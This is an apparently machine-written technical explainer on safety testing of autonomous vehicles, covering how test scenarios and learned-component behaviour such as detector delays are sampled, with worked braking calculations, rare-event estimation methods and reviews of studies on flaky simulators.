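# Sampling test scenarios together with learned-component behaviour in the safety testing of autonomous systems

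## Scenarios, learned components and what a safety test has to find

Safety testing of autonomous systems means running self-driving cars, drones and robots through many situations, mostly in simulation, to learn whether and how often they cause harm. The tester chooses the situations, including the shape of the road, the weather and what the other traffic does. These choices do not always determine what happens next, because parts of a modern autonomous system learn their behaviour through training instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An obstacle detector may pick out a pedestrian at once in one run and half a second late in the next, even though the tester specified the same situation for both. Joint sampling is a family of methods that vary the situation and the learned part's behaviour together.

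Safety tests are now part of the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that its system drives at least as well as a competent human. The virtual test tools must also meet credibility criteria.

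### The parts of the system

The traditional design is a chain of modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes what each one passes to the next. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception turns this data into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path that avoids them, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

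A learned component is any part of this chain whose behaviour comes from training. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that every module may mix machine learning with older techniques, and Kapse identifies perception as the place where models depend most on labelled training data. Mistakes in one module can affect later ones. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path, which can end in a collision. Modules also pass on limited information. A detector typically outputs only a box around each object and a class label. This discards information, but it lets a tester record everything the detector contributed to a run.

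Some newer systems have no such link. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to actuators with one neural network. Systems labelled "end-to-end" vary a good deal, though. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that they keep plenty of internal structure and differ from modular ones mainly in that their parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour. For testing, the learned component is then nearly the entire system, and it outputs planned paths or steering commands instead of bounding boxes.

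### One run in a closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it observes next. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle for a car with a learned obstacle detector. At each time step, the car's camera takes an image of the simulator's current snapshot of the world. The system pre-processes the image and passes it to the detector, which outputs boxes and labels. Other software turns these into driving commands. The simulator applies the commands and computes the next snapshot, and the cycle repeats until the run ends.

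If the detector misses a pedestrian in a set of recorded photographs, its accuracy score drops but the next photograph is unaffected. In the closed loop, a miss means the car fails to slow down, so the next image shows the pedestrian closer, with less road left for braking.

The scenario is everything outside the system that the test sets. Sharifi and colleagues describe theirs by the time of day, the weather, the town map, the car's start, destination and target speed, the number of pedestrians, and the number and positions of other vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines a scenario more loosely, as a sequence or combination of situations for assessing the safety requirements. It also defines the operational design domain as the range of conditions in which the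 system is meant to operate, including limits on such things as geography, time of day and road type. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that mostly adds rules for automated parking, changes neither definition. A motorway-only domain fixes the type of road and excludes most pedestrians but still contains an enormous number of scenarios.

A safety requirement rules out some bad event. One of Sharifi and colleagues' examples is that the car must keep at least 1.5 m from any vehicle in front. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aviation, that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Simulation suits such requirements because a single run can show that the system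 breaks them. A run that does so is called a violation.

Component behaviour is the sequence of outputs that the learned component produces during one run. Sharifi and colleagues define it as pairs of inputs and outputs, but their search changes only the outputs. The scenario indirectly determines the first input, and earlier outputs affect all later inputs.

### Why the verdict belongs to a pair

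Write u for the scenario, b for the component behaviour and r for the requirement. Sharifi and colleagues define a function f that measures, over the whole sequence of snapshots, how badly the car broke r. If f exceeds a small threshold ε, the run counts as a violation. The snapshots depend on what the detector output as well as on the road and the traffic, so the verdict is a function of both:

V(u, b) = 1 if f > ε, and 0 otherwise.

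Scenario-only sampling treats the verdict as a function of the scenario alone, V(u). This causes no error if every behaviour the component could show in a given scenario leads to the same verdict. One way to check is to repeat a scenario and see whether the verdict changes.

A learned component's behaviour can vary between runs of the same scenario, even though a trained network usually computes a fixed function. Much of this variation arises because the scenario description u records only a handful of settings. Glare, surface texture and sensor noise can differ between two runs with the same settings, changing many of the millions of pixel values in a camera image. Sharifi and colleagues point out that a deep network can produce very different outputs from similar inputs. Retraining adds variation over a longer period, because the developer installs a new detector that behaves differently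 in the old scenarios.

Many wrong outputs do no harm. If the detector labels an animal on the road as a pedestrian, the car stops, as it should. Testers therefore can't just count detector errors; they have to simulate each scenario together with the detector's outputs. Even the same pair of scenario and outputs may give different results, because CARLA, the driving simulator that Sharifi and colleagues use, moves pedestrians at random. So they treat regions of pairs as more or less likely to produce violations, and do not look for a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe.

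### A car, an obstacle and a late detection

A small example makes the difference between V(u) and V(u, b) concrete. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road and brakes at 8 m/s². From the moment it starts braking it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. An obstacle becomes visible at distance g, and the detector reports it after a delay of d seconds, during which the car covers another 20d metres at full speed. So the car crashes when 20d + 25 > g, or

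d > (g − 25)/20.

The scenario here is a single number, g, and the detector's behaviour reduces to a single number, d, which summarises a sequence of outputs. If the detector produces ten outputs a second and misses the obstacle in the first two, the delay d is about 0.2 s.

Let g be uniform between 30 and 80 m. Suppose the tester measures the detector's average delay as 0.2 s and uses that constant in the simulation. The car then travels 4 m before it brakes and needs 29 m in total to stop. The closest obstacle appears at 30 m, so the car never crashes in simulation, however finely the tester samples the distances.

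Now let d vary around the same average. Take an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and longer ones grow steadily rarer; the chance that d exceeds t seconds is e^(−t/0.2). Putting the crash condition in place of t gives the crash probability at a fixed distance:

P(crash | g) = e^(−(g − 25)/4).

Averaging this over all distances from 30 to 80 m gives

P(crash) = (1/50) ∫ e^(−(g − 25)/4) dg = (4/50) × (e^(−1.25) − e^(−13.75)) ≈ 0.08 × 0.2865 ≈ 0.023.

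About 2.3% of runs crash, with the same car, the same scenarios and the same average delay.

| Distance at which the obstacle becomes visible | Longest delay without a crash | Runs that crash |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.25 s | 28.7% |
| 40 m | 0.75 s | 2.4% |
| 50 m | 1.25 s | 0.19% |
| 80 m | 2.75 s | about 1 in a million |

Roughly 92% of the crashes come from obstacles that appear within 40 m, which make up a fifth of the scenarios.

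The figure of 2.3% depends on the delay's exponential distribution. If the delay were spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.25 s, the average would again be 0.2 s but the car would never crash, so the tester who used a constant would have been right. The result depends on how often the component is much slower than usual, which an average does not show. The example also assumes that d is independent of g. A real detector may well take longer over a small, distant obstacle, and the tester would then need the distribution of delays at each distance.

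European law uses a similar calculation. When another road user cuts into the car's lane, the car must avoid a crash if the time to collision is above a minimum set by the European Commission. The formula assumes that the car takes 0.1 s to start emergency braking and another 0.3 s to reach full deceleration, which is 6 m/s² for an ordinary vehicle. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 s. The 0.1 s helps determine which cut-ins the car must avoid hitting, but it does not describe how any particular detector behaves. By the same formula, a car that took 0.5 s to start braking would need 2.04 s, so it would hit some of the vehicles the rule requires it to avoid.

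A scenario-only test can still encounter a late detection. If the real detector runs inside the loop, every run samples some detector behaviour, whether or not the tester records it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, define the crash rate as the average, over driving environments x, of the probability of a crash given x. They sample only the environment, and any randomness in the car is part of that conditional probability. Over enough runs, the estimated rate can be accurate. But the tester cannot choose to test a late detection, and one run per scenario is not enough to judge that scenario's risk. With the obstacle at 30 m, for example, a single run ends safely 71% of the time.

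The same difficulty affects ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a function falls short without any fault. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain that the standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. A scenario in which an obstacle appears at 40 m fits neither "safe" nor "unsafe" very well, because it is safe in about 98 runs out of 100.

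### Three aims

Testers run these simulations for different reasons, and the reason affects which runs are worth paying for.

A developer who is still debugging wants to know whether the system can fail and what a failure looks like, so any violation is enough. In the braking example, the pair (30 m, 0.3 s) is a violation because the car needs 31 m to stop. Corso and colleagues call this search falsification. Their formulas vary a single disturbance x in the environment, but the pair (u, b) can replace it. Falsification doesn't require knowing how common the pair is. A stricter version looks for the most likely failure, which here is an obstacle at 30 m with a delay just over 0.25 s. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), both searches tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the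 space unexplored. A search that finds no failure is also evidence only about the space it covered. If the delay is fixed at 0.2 s, for example, the search can't find the failure at 0.3 s.

A developer can use a map of where violations begin to decide how good the component has to be and when the car should stop relying on it. In the example, the map is the line d = (g − 25)/20. Sharifi and colleagues call this line the hazard boundary and want it for monitors that watch the component while the car drives and trigger a fallback, such as pulling over onto the shoulder. The map also stays the same when the detector changes, even though the crash probability falls from 2.3% to 0.33% if a better model halves the average delay to 0.1 s.

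A regulator mostly needs the probability of failure. Corso and colleagues link this probability to acceptance and certification, and the legal definitions also support its use. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar service, and suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such systems to market. Liu and colleagues propose that an independent tester both run a pass-or-fail test of basic driving skills, much like a human driver's test, and estimate the crash rate statistically.

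Converting a simulation result into an hourly rate requires further assumptions. If one in ten of the crashes in the braking example killed someone, the car could meet such an obstacle no more than once in about 23,000 hours, or two and a half years of non-stop driving, to stay within 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour. The estimate also needs a distribution over scenarios and another over component behaviour in each scenario, and an error in either directly affects the result.

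*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation can also cover the other tasks, because a method that estimates the probability finds failures along the way and can pick out the most likely one. In the braking example, this works even with plain random sampling, since ten thousand runs would contain about 230 crashes. That is enough for a decent estimate and a rough idea of where the line between crashes and safe runs lies. If only one run in ten million ended in a crash, ten thousand runs would almost certainly contain none, so the tester would have to decide which question to use the simulation budget for.

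## How test scenarios are selected

Before a simulator can run a scenario, every quantity in it needs a value. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a verbal description, such as a car driving fast on a straight road. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a speed between 10 and 20 m/s, and sometimes a probability distribution over that range. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, such as a speed of 15 m/s. Selecting tests means deciding which logical scenarios matter and which concrete ones to run. The survey sorts the quantities into five layers: the road itself, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, and weather and lighting. The layers do not include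 the output of the car's own detector.

### Catalogues and standards

The simplest procedure is to run a fixed list of scenarios, compiled from expert knowledge or accident records, and record a pass or fail for each. Every system faces the same tests, so a fixed list suits official approval and comparisons between systems or software versions.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), known as ISO 34502, sets out how to compile a list of test scenarios for automated cars on motorways. It defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. The tester sets a safety objective, works out which scenarios are relevant, identifies the risk factors in them and then chooses concrete values. The standard groups critical scenarios by whether the risk comes from traffic, perception or vehicle control. Each group has its own annex, and the one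 on perception is by far the longest.

Perception disturbances therefore count as part of a scenario, but the scenario-based analysis covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and leaves out weaknesses of a particular implementation. ISO's two examples of such weaknesses are the limits of a machine-learning algorithm in classifying a detected object and random hardware faults in a sensor. By this rule, a low sun that dazzles the camera belongs in the catalogue, but a detector that mistakes a clearly visible cyclist for a road sign does not. Leaving out implementation makes the catalogue useful to regulators because it then works for any manufacturer's car. ISO leaves the learned component's weaknesses to a separate analysis that starts from the system, though the results of that analysis can become test scenarios too. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's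 *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* likewise has an annex of evaluation scenarios for perception disturbances.

Even a catalogue of ordinary manoeuvres quickly becomes too long to run in full. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects a small subset that is as spread out as possible. It labels each scenario by what the tested car is doing, where each other road user is, and what that road user is doing. The distance between two scenarios is the number of labels that differ. The algorithm repeatedly adds the scenario farthest from those already chosen. With two other vehicles and one pedestrian, there are 3,232 possible scenarios of seven labels each. After 100 picks, every remaining scenario differed from at least one chosen scenario by no more than two labels. The benchmark contains these 100, another 100 without a pedestrian, and 27 near-accidents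 reconstructed from Californian collision reports.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warn that repeatedly using a small set of tests often leads to overfitting, so a car can pass them all without being safe in other situations. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, question testing only hard cases, which assumes that a car that passes a hard test would also pass an easier one. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested were not that consistent.

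### Random sampling from traffic data

A catalogue doesn't give the probability of a violation. To estimate that probability, the tester has to draw scenarios about as often as they occur on the road, which requires a probability distribution p(u) over scenarios u. Norden and colleagues used a model of human drivers that earlier work had validated on recorded motorway traffic. They describe learning such a distribution as an open problem.

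Given p(u), the plain Monte Carlo method draws N scenarios independently and runs each one. Let Vᵢ be 1 if run i ends in a violation and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the violation probability μ is the fraction of violations:

μ̂ = (V₁ + … + V_N)/N.

Each Vᵢ has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ), and averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative error:

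√(μ(1 − μ)/N) / μ = √((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ) for small μ.

Nμ is the expected number of violations, so the accuracy depends on how many violations the tester sees. In the braking example, 10,000 runs contain about 230 crashes and the relative error is 6.5%. An error of 1% takes about 10,000 violations. If μ is 10⁻⁶, the tester needs

N = 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01²) = 10¹⁰ runs.

Chang and colleagues report that each iteration of their tests takes roughly 20 seconds. At that rate, this would take one computer about 6,300 years.

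Plain sampling is still useful because it is unbiased, runs in parallel, and requires no guess about where the failures are. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that, on a two-dimensional test problem, more elaborate methods did better only when the failure probability was below about 10⁻³. For more common failures, the overhead of these methods made them less efficient than plain sampling.

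### Guided search for violations

In falsification, the developer searches for any violation and can use the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario. This requires a simulator and a score for how close each run came to a violation.

The score has to distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass so that the search can tell which scenarios are closer to failure. In *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) use the negative of the smallest distance between the two vehicles, so closer passes score higher. If the vehicles collide, the score is half their relative speed at impact. A genetic algorithm then keeps and varies the scenarios that score well. To keep the search from settling on one kind of crash, the method groups scenarios by the angles between the vehicles at the most dangerous moment and preserves good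 candidates from different groups.

Chang and colleagues combine their catalogue with guided search. Each of their 227 scenarios specifies a range for quantities such as speed and braking force. A bandit algorithm, which favours choices that have worked well before but still tries others, picks 30 sets of values per scenario. They tested a rule-based planner and a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They scored both on 19 rules, from avoiding collisions to passenger comfort.

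In the common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs and the learned policy in 96.9%. The search was looking for violations, and drifting from the centre of the lane can count as one, so these are not crash rates. Chang and colleagues also computed a severity score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to important rules. The two drivers scored nearly the same in those common scenarios (0.127 for the planner and 0.134 for the learned policy), but the planner did much worse in the near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists (0.470 against 0.252). The choice of scenarios for the catalogue therefore affects which driver looks safer.

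Another way to guide the search is to start from runs that almost failed. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, do this with a tool named Foresee. Foresee takes a run that ended safely and uses positions and speeds to find moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It cuts out a few seconds around each moment, swaps the other road user for a similar one or changes its steering, and runs the clip again.

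They tried Foresee in the CARLA simulator on InterFuser and TransFuser, two systems that use neural networks to plan a path from camera and lidar data. For comparison, they also picked moments at random and with SelfOracle, an earlier tool that flags unusual camera images. Because CARLA runs are not fully repeatable, they ran everything three times and averaged the number of collisions. With ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per run, the results were:

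| System tested | Random moments | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| TransFuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |

Across both systems, Foresee found 129% more collisions than random selection and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser; on TransFuser, the advantage over random selection was statistically very small. Naziri and Stocco also tested clips around every second of the InterFuser runs. This exhaustive search found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found about 94 in 6.4 hours, or about four times as many per hour.

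A search for dangerous scenarios can also produce crashes that no car could have avoided. Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a car fails because another vehicle cut in too sharply for its brakes, not because of its software. To rule this out, testers must check that a safe response was physically possible. Testers can use the European cut-in formula to do this for one manoeuvre. Norden and colleagues object separately that falsification often returns exotic scenarios that don't help developers decide what to fix first.

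### Predicting failures before running them

When each simulator run is slow, the tester can train a surrogate model on a log of earlier runs to quickly predict which scenarios will fail. The surrogate ranks thousands of candidates, and the tester runs only the highest-ranked ones in the simulator.

Earlier surrogates mostly predicted pass or fail directly from the scenario's settings. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a world model, a neural network that predicts, at each step of a run, the next observation, the agent's next action, whether the run ends and whether it ends in failure. For a new scenario, the model generates several imagined runs and averages their predicted chances of failure.

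Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with other surrogates on agents trained by reinforcement learning for three tasks: parking a car, keeping a simulated humanoid upright and driving a small car around a track. For each method, they ran up to 50 selected scenarios in the real simulator and counted only failures missing from the training log. For parking, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures on average, against 11.2 for the best competing surrogate. The averages were 12.2 against 6.8 for driving and 21.5 against 17.6 for the humanoid, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant. Random selection found only 0.5 new failures in the parking task, so even the weaker surrogates can save many runs.

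The logs can be out of date because they record runs made while the agent was still training, and the finished agent may behave differently. When Xu and colleagues repeated 5,162 of the driving scenarios with the finished agent, 518 outcomes (about 10%) changed, so those outcomes had depended on the version of the agent as well as on the track.

Testers can also save time by speeding up the simulation. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) used one bandit algorithm to choose 16 simulator settings, such as shadows, viewing distance and lidar detail, and another to learn which scenarios tended to fail. They rewarded settings that ran quickly and produced the same test result as the full-quality simulation. This made finding a failure up to 18 times faster. However, the tested car used a real neural-network detector, and removing shadows changes the images the detector receives.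 A lower-quality simulation can therefore cause a missed detection that would not happen at full quality, or fail to reproduce one that would.

### Estimating rare probabilities

Guided search finds rare violations but loses track of how probable they are. Importance sampling keeps the probability. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q(u), in which violations are more common than under p(u), and then corrects for the difference. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q:

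μ = ∫ V(u) p(u) du = ∫ V(u) [p(u)/q(u)] q(u) du.

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so the estimate becomes

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ V(uᵢ) w(uᵢ), with w(u) = p(u)/q(u).

If q produces a scenario four times too often, a violation in that scenario counts as a quarter of a violation. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every scenario in which a violation is possible.

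In the braking example, suppose the tester uses 80% of the runs for obstacles that appear at 30 to 40 m, which make up 20% of real cases, and the other 20% for obstacles at 40 to 80 m. A crash in the near group has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and one in the far group has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4. About 8.5% of runs now end in a crash, but the weighted estimate is still 2.3% on average. With 10,000 runs, the relative error falls from 6.5% to 4.8%. The few crashes in the far group limit the gain because each has a large weight. If q gives almost no probability to an important region, the tester may see no crashes there and get an estimate that is too low but looks precise.

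The ideal proposal would draw only violations, in proportion to p(u), but constructing it requires knowing μ already. Multilevel splitting approaches it in stages. Let s(u) measure how safe a run was, for instance by the smallest distance to another vehicle, and count a run as a violation if s falls below γ. The tester chooses intermediate thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = γ and writes

μ = P(s < L₁) × P(s < L₂ | s < L₁) × … × P(s < L_K | s < L_{K−1}).

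A probability of 10⁻⁶ can be written as a product of six factors of 1/10, each easy to estimate. After each stage, the tester keeps the runs below the threshold, copies them and makes small random changes to produce new scenarios that are also below it. With N independent runs per stage, each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, and the six add up to roughly 54/N. A relative error of 1% would then take about 540,000 runs per stage, or 3.2 million in total, instead of the 10¹⁰ needed with direct sampling. In practice the copies are not independent, so more runs are needed.

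Norden and colleagues applied this approach to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system with a learned perception module. They estimated that it fails once per 1,250 miles of simulated motorway driving, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need.

Neural bridge sampling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, replaces the hard thresholds with gradual ones. Stage k draws scenarios in proportion to

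ρₖ(u) = p(u) × exp(−βₖ max(s(u) − γ, 0)).

With β₀ = 0, this is ordinary traffic. As β grows, safe scenarios become less and less likely, until almost only violations remain. Let Zₖ be the total mass of ρₖ, its integral over all scenarios. The ratios Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ play the part of the conditional probabilities, and μ is their product multiplied by the fraction of violations in the last stage. To estimate each ratio, the method uses samples from both neighbouring stages:

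Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = Eₖ₋₁[√(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁)] / Eₖ[√(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ)],

where Eₖ is the average over scenarios from stage k. This works well when the two stages overlap. A neural network helps by transforming each stage's samples towards the same bell-shaped distribution, which increases the overlap. The gradual thresholds also let the method follow the slope of s towards more dangerous scenarios.

Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of runs on each problem, between 50,000 and 100,000. For a rocket that misses its landing pad about 23 times in a million, the typical relative error was 10% for neural bridge sampling and 105% for plain sampling. They also compared two neural-network agents in a racing game. The agents' average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but one fell to a very low score about 2.5 times as often as the other. The estimates of how often this happened were rougher,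 varying by about 48% and 35% across repeats. On a control task with an irregularly shaped failure region, ordinary multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling.

These methods suit a tester who needs to estimate a small probability and has a trustworthy p(u). Sinha and colleagues assume that p(u) is known, and caution that the system could look safer than it is if p(u) differs from real conditions.

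### What the methods hold fixed

Most of these tests run the real learned component. The tester chooses the scenario u but not the component's behaviour b. The trained network and the simulator determine the probability p(b | u) of that behaviour.

| Test | What the tester varies | What happens to the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| ScenicRules | Speeds, braking and other scenario settings | The trained policy responds to each scenario |
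| Foresee | A nearby road user's model and steering | The driving networks respond, and may differ between repetitions |
| DreamTest | The starting configuration | The world model imitates the agent during the search, and the real agent runs in the final check |
| OpenPilot | Surrounding traffic | The perception network runs in software modified to be deterministic |
| Neural bridge sampling, racing game | The shape of the track | The image-based agents respond to each track |

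In some of these set-ups, fixing u also fixes b. Javanmardi and colleagues assume that each set of parameters leads to exactly one trajectory. Norden and colleagues made OpenPilot's normally asynchronous software run deterministically, which makes failures easy to reproduce but removes any variation that timing would cause in the real car. Where b does vary, the estimated probability is reliable only if the simulated component varies in the same way as the real one.

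Choosing only u also limits how much importance sampling can help. In the braking example, let c(g) be the probability of a crash when the obstacle appears at distance g. If the tester can choose only g, the lowest variance comes from drawing g in proportion to p(g)√c(g). The variance per run is then

(∫ p(g) √c(g) dg)² − μ² ≈ 0.0073 − 0.0005 = 0.0068,

compared with 0.0224 for plain sampling. Even the best possible choice of distances therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of only 3.3. Most of the remaining variance comes from the detector, because even at 30 m about 71% of runs end safely. Importance sampling over the component's outputs removes this limit by making late detections more frequent as well.

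## Checking whether scenarios alone decide the outcome

Sampling component behaviour takes extra work and is worthwhile only if the scenario alone does not determine every verdict. A tester can check this in a pilot study before the main campaign by running each scenario several times with the same settings and separating the variation in outcomes between scenarios from the variation within them. If the variation within scenarios is large, the next step is to find its cause.

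### Splitting the variation

Let c(u) be the probability that a run of scenario u ends in a violation. The verdict V is 0 or 1, so its variance within that scenario is c(u)(1 − c(u)). The law of total variance divides the overall variance in two:

Var(V) = Var(c(u)) + E[c(u)(1 − c(u))].

The first term measures how much the violation probability differs between scenarios. The second measures the average variation that remains once the scenario is fixed. If every scenario either always passes or always fails, the second term is zero and sampling scenarios alone accounts for all the variation in the outcome.

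In the braking example, c(g) = e^(−(g − 25)/4) and its mean is μ ≈ 0.0229. The mean of its square is

E[c²] = (2/50) × (e^(−2.5) − e^(−27.5)) ≈ 0.0033.

The three variances follow:

- total: μ − μ² ≈ 0.0224
- between distances: E[c²] − μ² ≈ 0.0028
- within distances: μ − E[c²] ≈ 0.0196

About 88% of the variance therefore lies within scenarios, and the distance at which the obstacle appears accounts for the other 12%. When violations are rare in every scenario, c(1 − c) is almost equal to c and nearly all the variance lies within scenarios, so a high within-scenario share does not mean that the car is dangerous.

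In practice the tester doesn't know c(u), but two runs per scenario are enough to estimate the split. Two runs disagree with probability 2c(u)(1 − c(u)), so half the fraction of disagreeing pairs estimates the second term. In the braking example, about 3.9% of pairs would disagree. If k of a scenario's r runs end in a violation, the estimate is the average of k(r − k)/(r(r − 1)) over the scenarios. The same law applies to a graded score, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. Such a score can show variation even when every run passes.

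The share of scenarios with mixed verdicts is easier to report, but it depends on the number of repeats. In the braking example, 13% of scenarios would have both a crash and a safe run within ten runs, and 31% would within a hundred, while the 88% would stay the same.

### How many repeats

A violation with probability p appears at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To see a 5% violation with 95% confidence, the tester needs

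n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

which means 59 runs. Ten runs would catch it only 40% of the time. For rarer violations, the number of runs is roughly 3/p.

In an early experiment for *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) found that 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical and three deviated by more than 10 cm. A batch of 100 repeats would have missed all such deviations about 74% of the time, so they repeated each later test 1,000 times.

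Few testers have time to repeat every scenario many times with a full driving system. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) recommends at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. These 300 runs can reveal whether a test suite is unstable, but ten runs are too few to rule out a 5% chance of violation in any single scenario. A sensible plan is to start with many scenarios and few repeats, then use the remaining runs to repeat the scenarios that passed narrowly.

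### How often verdicts change

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, built SDC-Scissor, a tool that predicts which lane-keeping tests a car will fail so that developers can skip the others. Each test put one car on an empty road in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. They discarded tests that gave unstable results, which does little harm if the simulator causes the instability. In the braking example, however, every scenario that can end in a crash can also end safely, so with enough repeats the tester would discard all the crashes.

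Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common unstable tests are, meaning tests that pass in some runs and fail in others. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of five set-ups, except the slow TransFuser, which had 100, and ran every test ten times. They fixed the random seeds they could control and kept the simulator in step with the driving software. The table gives the share of tests that were unstable.

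| Driving system | Staying in lane | Keeping a distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG's built-in driver, empty road | 1% | not tested |
| Pylot in CARLA | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| CARLA's built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| TransFuser in CARLA | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, town with traffic | 67% | 74% |

Pylot is a modular system with several neural networks and a conventional controller, while TransFuser uses one network. Amini and colleagues conclude that modular systems are more stable because the controller can correct noisy network outputs. Their results support this for lane keeping but not for keeping a distance, where Pylot's verdicts changed slightly more often than TransFuser's. CARLA's built-in driver uses no deep neural network, so an unstable verdict does not prove that a learned component is responsible.

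For Pylot's distance requirement, 66 tests failed at least once in ten runs, and 64 of them also passed at least once, which suggests that almost every test that could fail could also pass. With only one run per test, Amini and colleagues found 19 failures in 1,000 tests. If the 66 tests were all equally likely to fail, each had about a 29% chance of failing, and roughly 73% of the variance in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same test. That share would be lower if some of the 66 tests failed much more often than others.

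The repeats uncovered more failing tests, but they took ten times as many runs. At the same rate, 10,000 fresh tests would have produced about 190 failures. Repeats are better for diagnosis than for finding failures. To reduce the number of runs, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a single run, which tests would vary. On Pylot, a search that repeated only the tests predicted to vary needed 3,631 runs instead of 10,000, though the worst cases it found were less severe.

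Another way to see the split is to change one quantity in small steps and plot how often the car succeeds. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, call this plot a failure-boundary profile. It has one curve for how often the car attempts a passage and another for how often it gets through without contact. A steep curve means the quantity almost decides the outcome.

In one set of scenarios, two parked cars leave a corridor that ranges from 3.64 m wide to fully closed. In all three repetitions, a rule-based driver switched from stopping to passing cleanly at a width between 3.02 m and 3.26 m. In another set, the car must turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic. The learned driver TFv6 crashed at both long and short gaps, so a tester cannot predict from gap length alone whether it will crash. Bulat and colleagues put its crash boundary at 2.87 seconds, with an interval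 from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds that spans most of the range they tested.

### Finding the cause

Outcomes can differ for four reasons, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Possible cause | What the tester keeps the same | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator is not deterministic | The scenario and a recording of the component's outputs | Replays the recording several times in the simulator |
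| The component is random | A recording of the sensor data | Feeds it to the component several times, outside the simulator |
| The component reacts to details that the scenario does not record | The scenario settings and all random seeds | Changes one detail at a time, such as a texture or the sensor noise |
| The developer has replaced or retrained the component | The scenario, its details and the random seeds | Swaps the old component for the new one |

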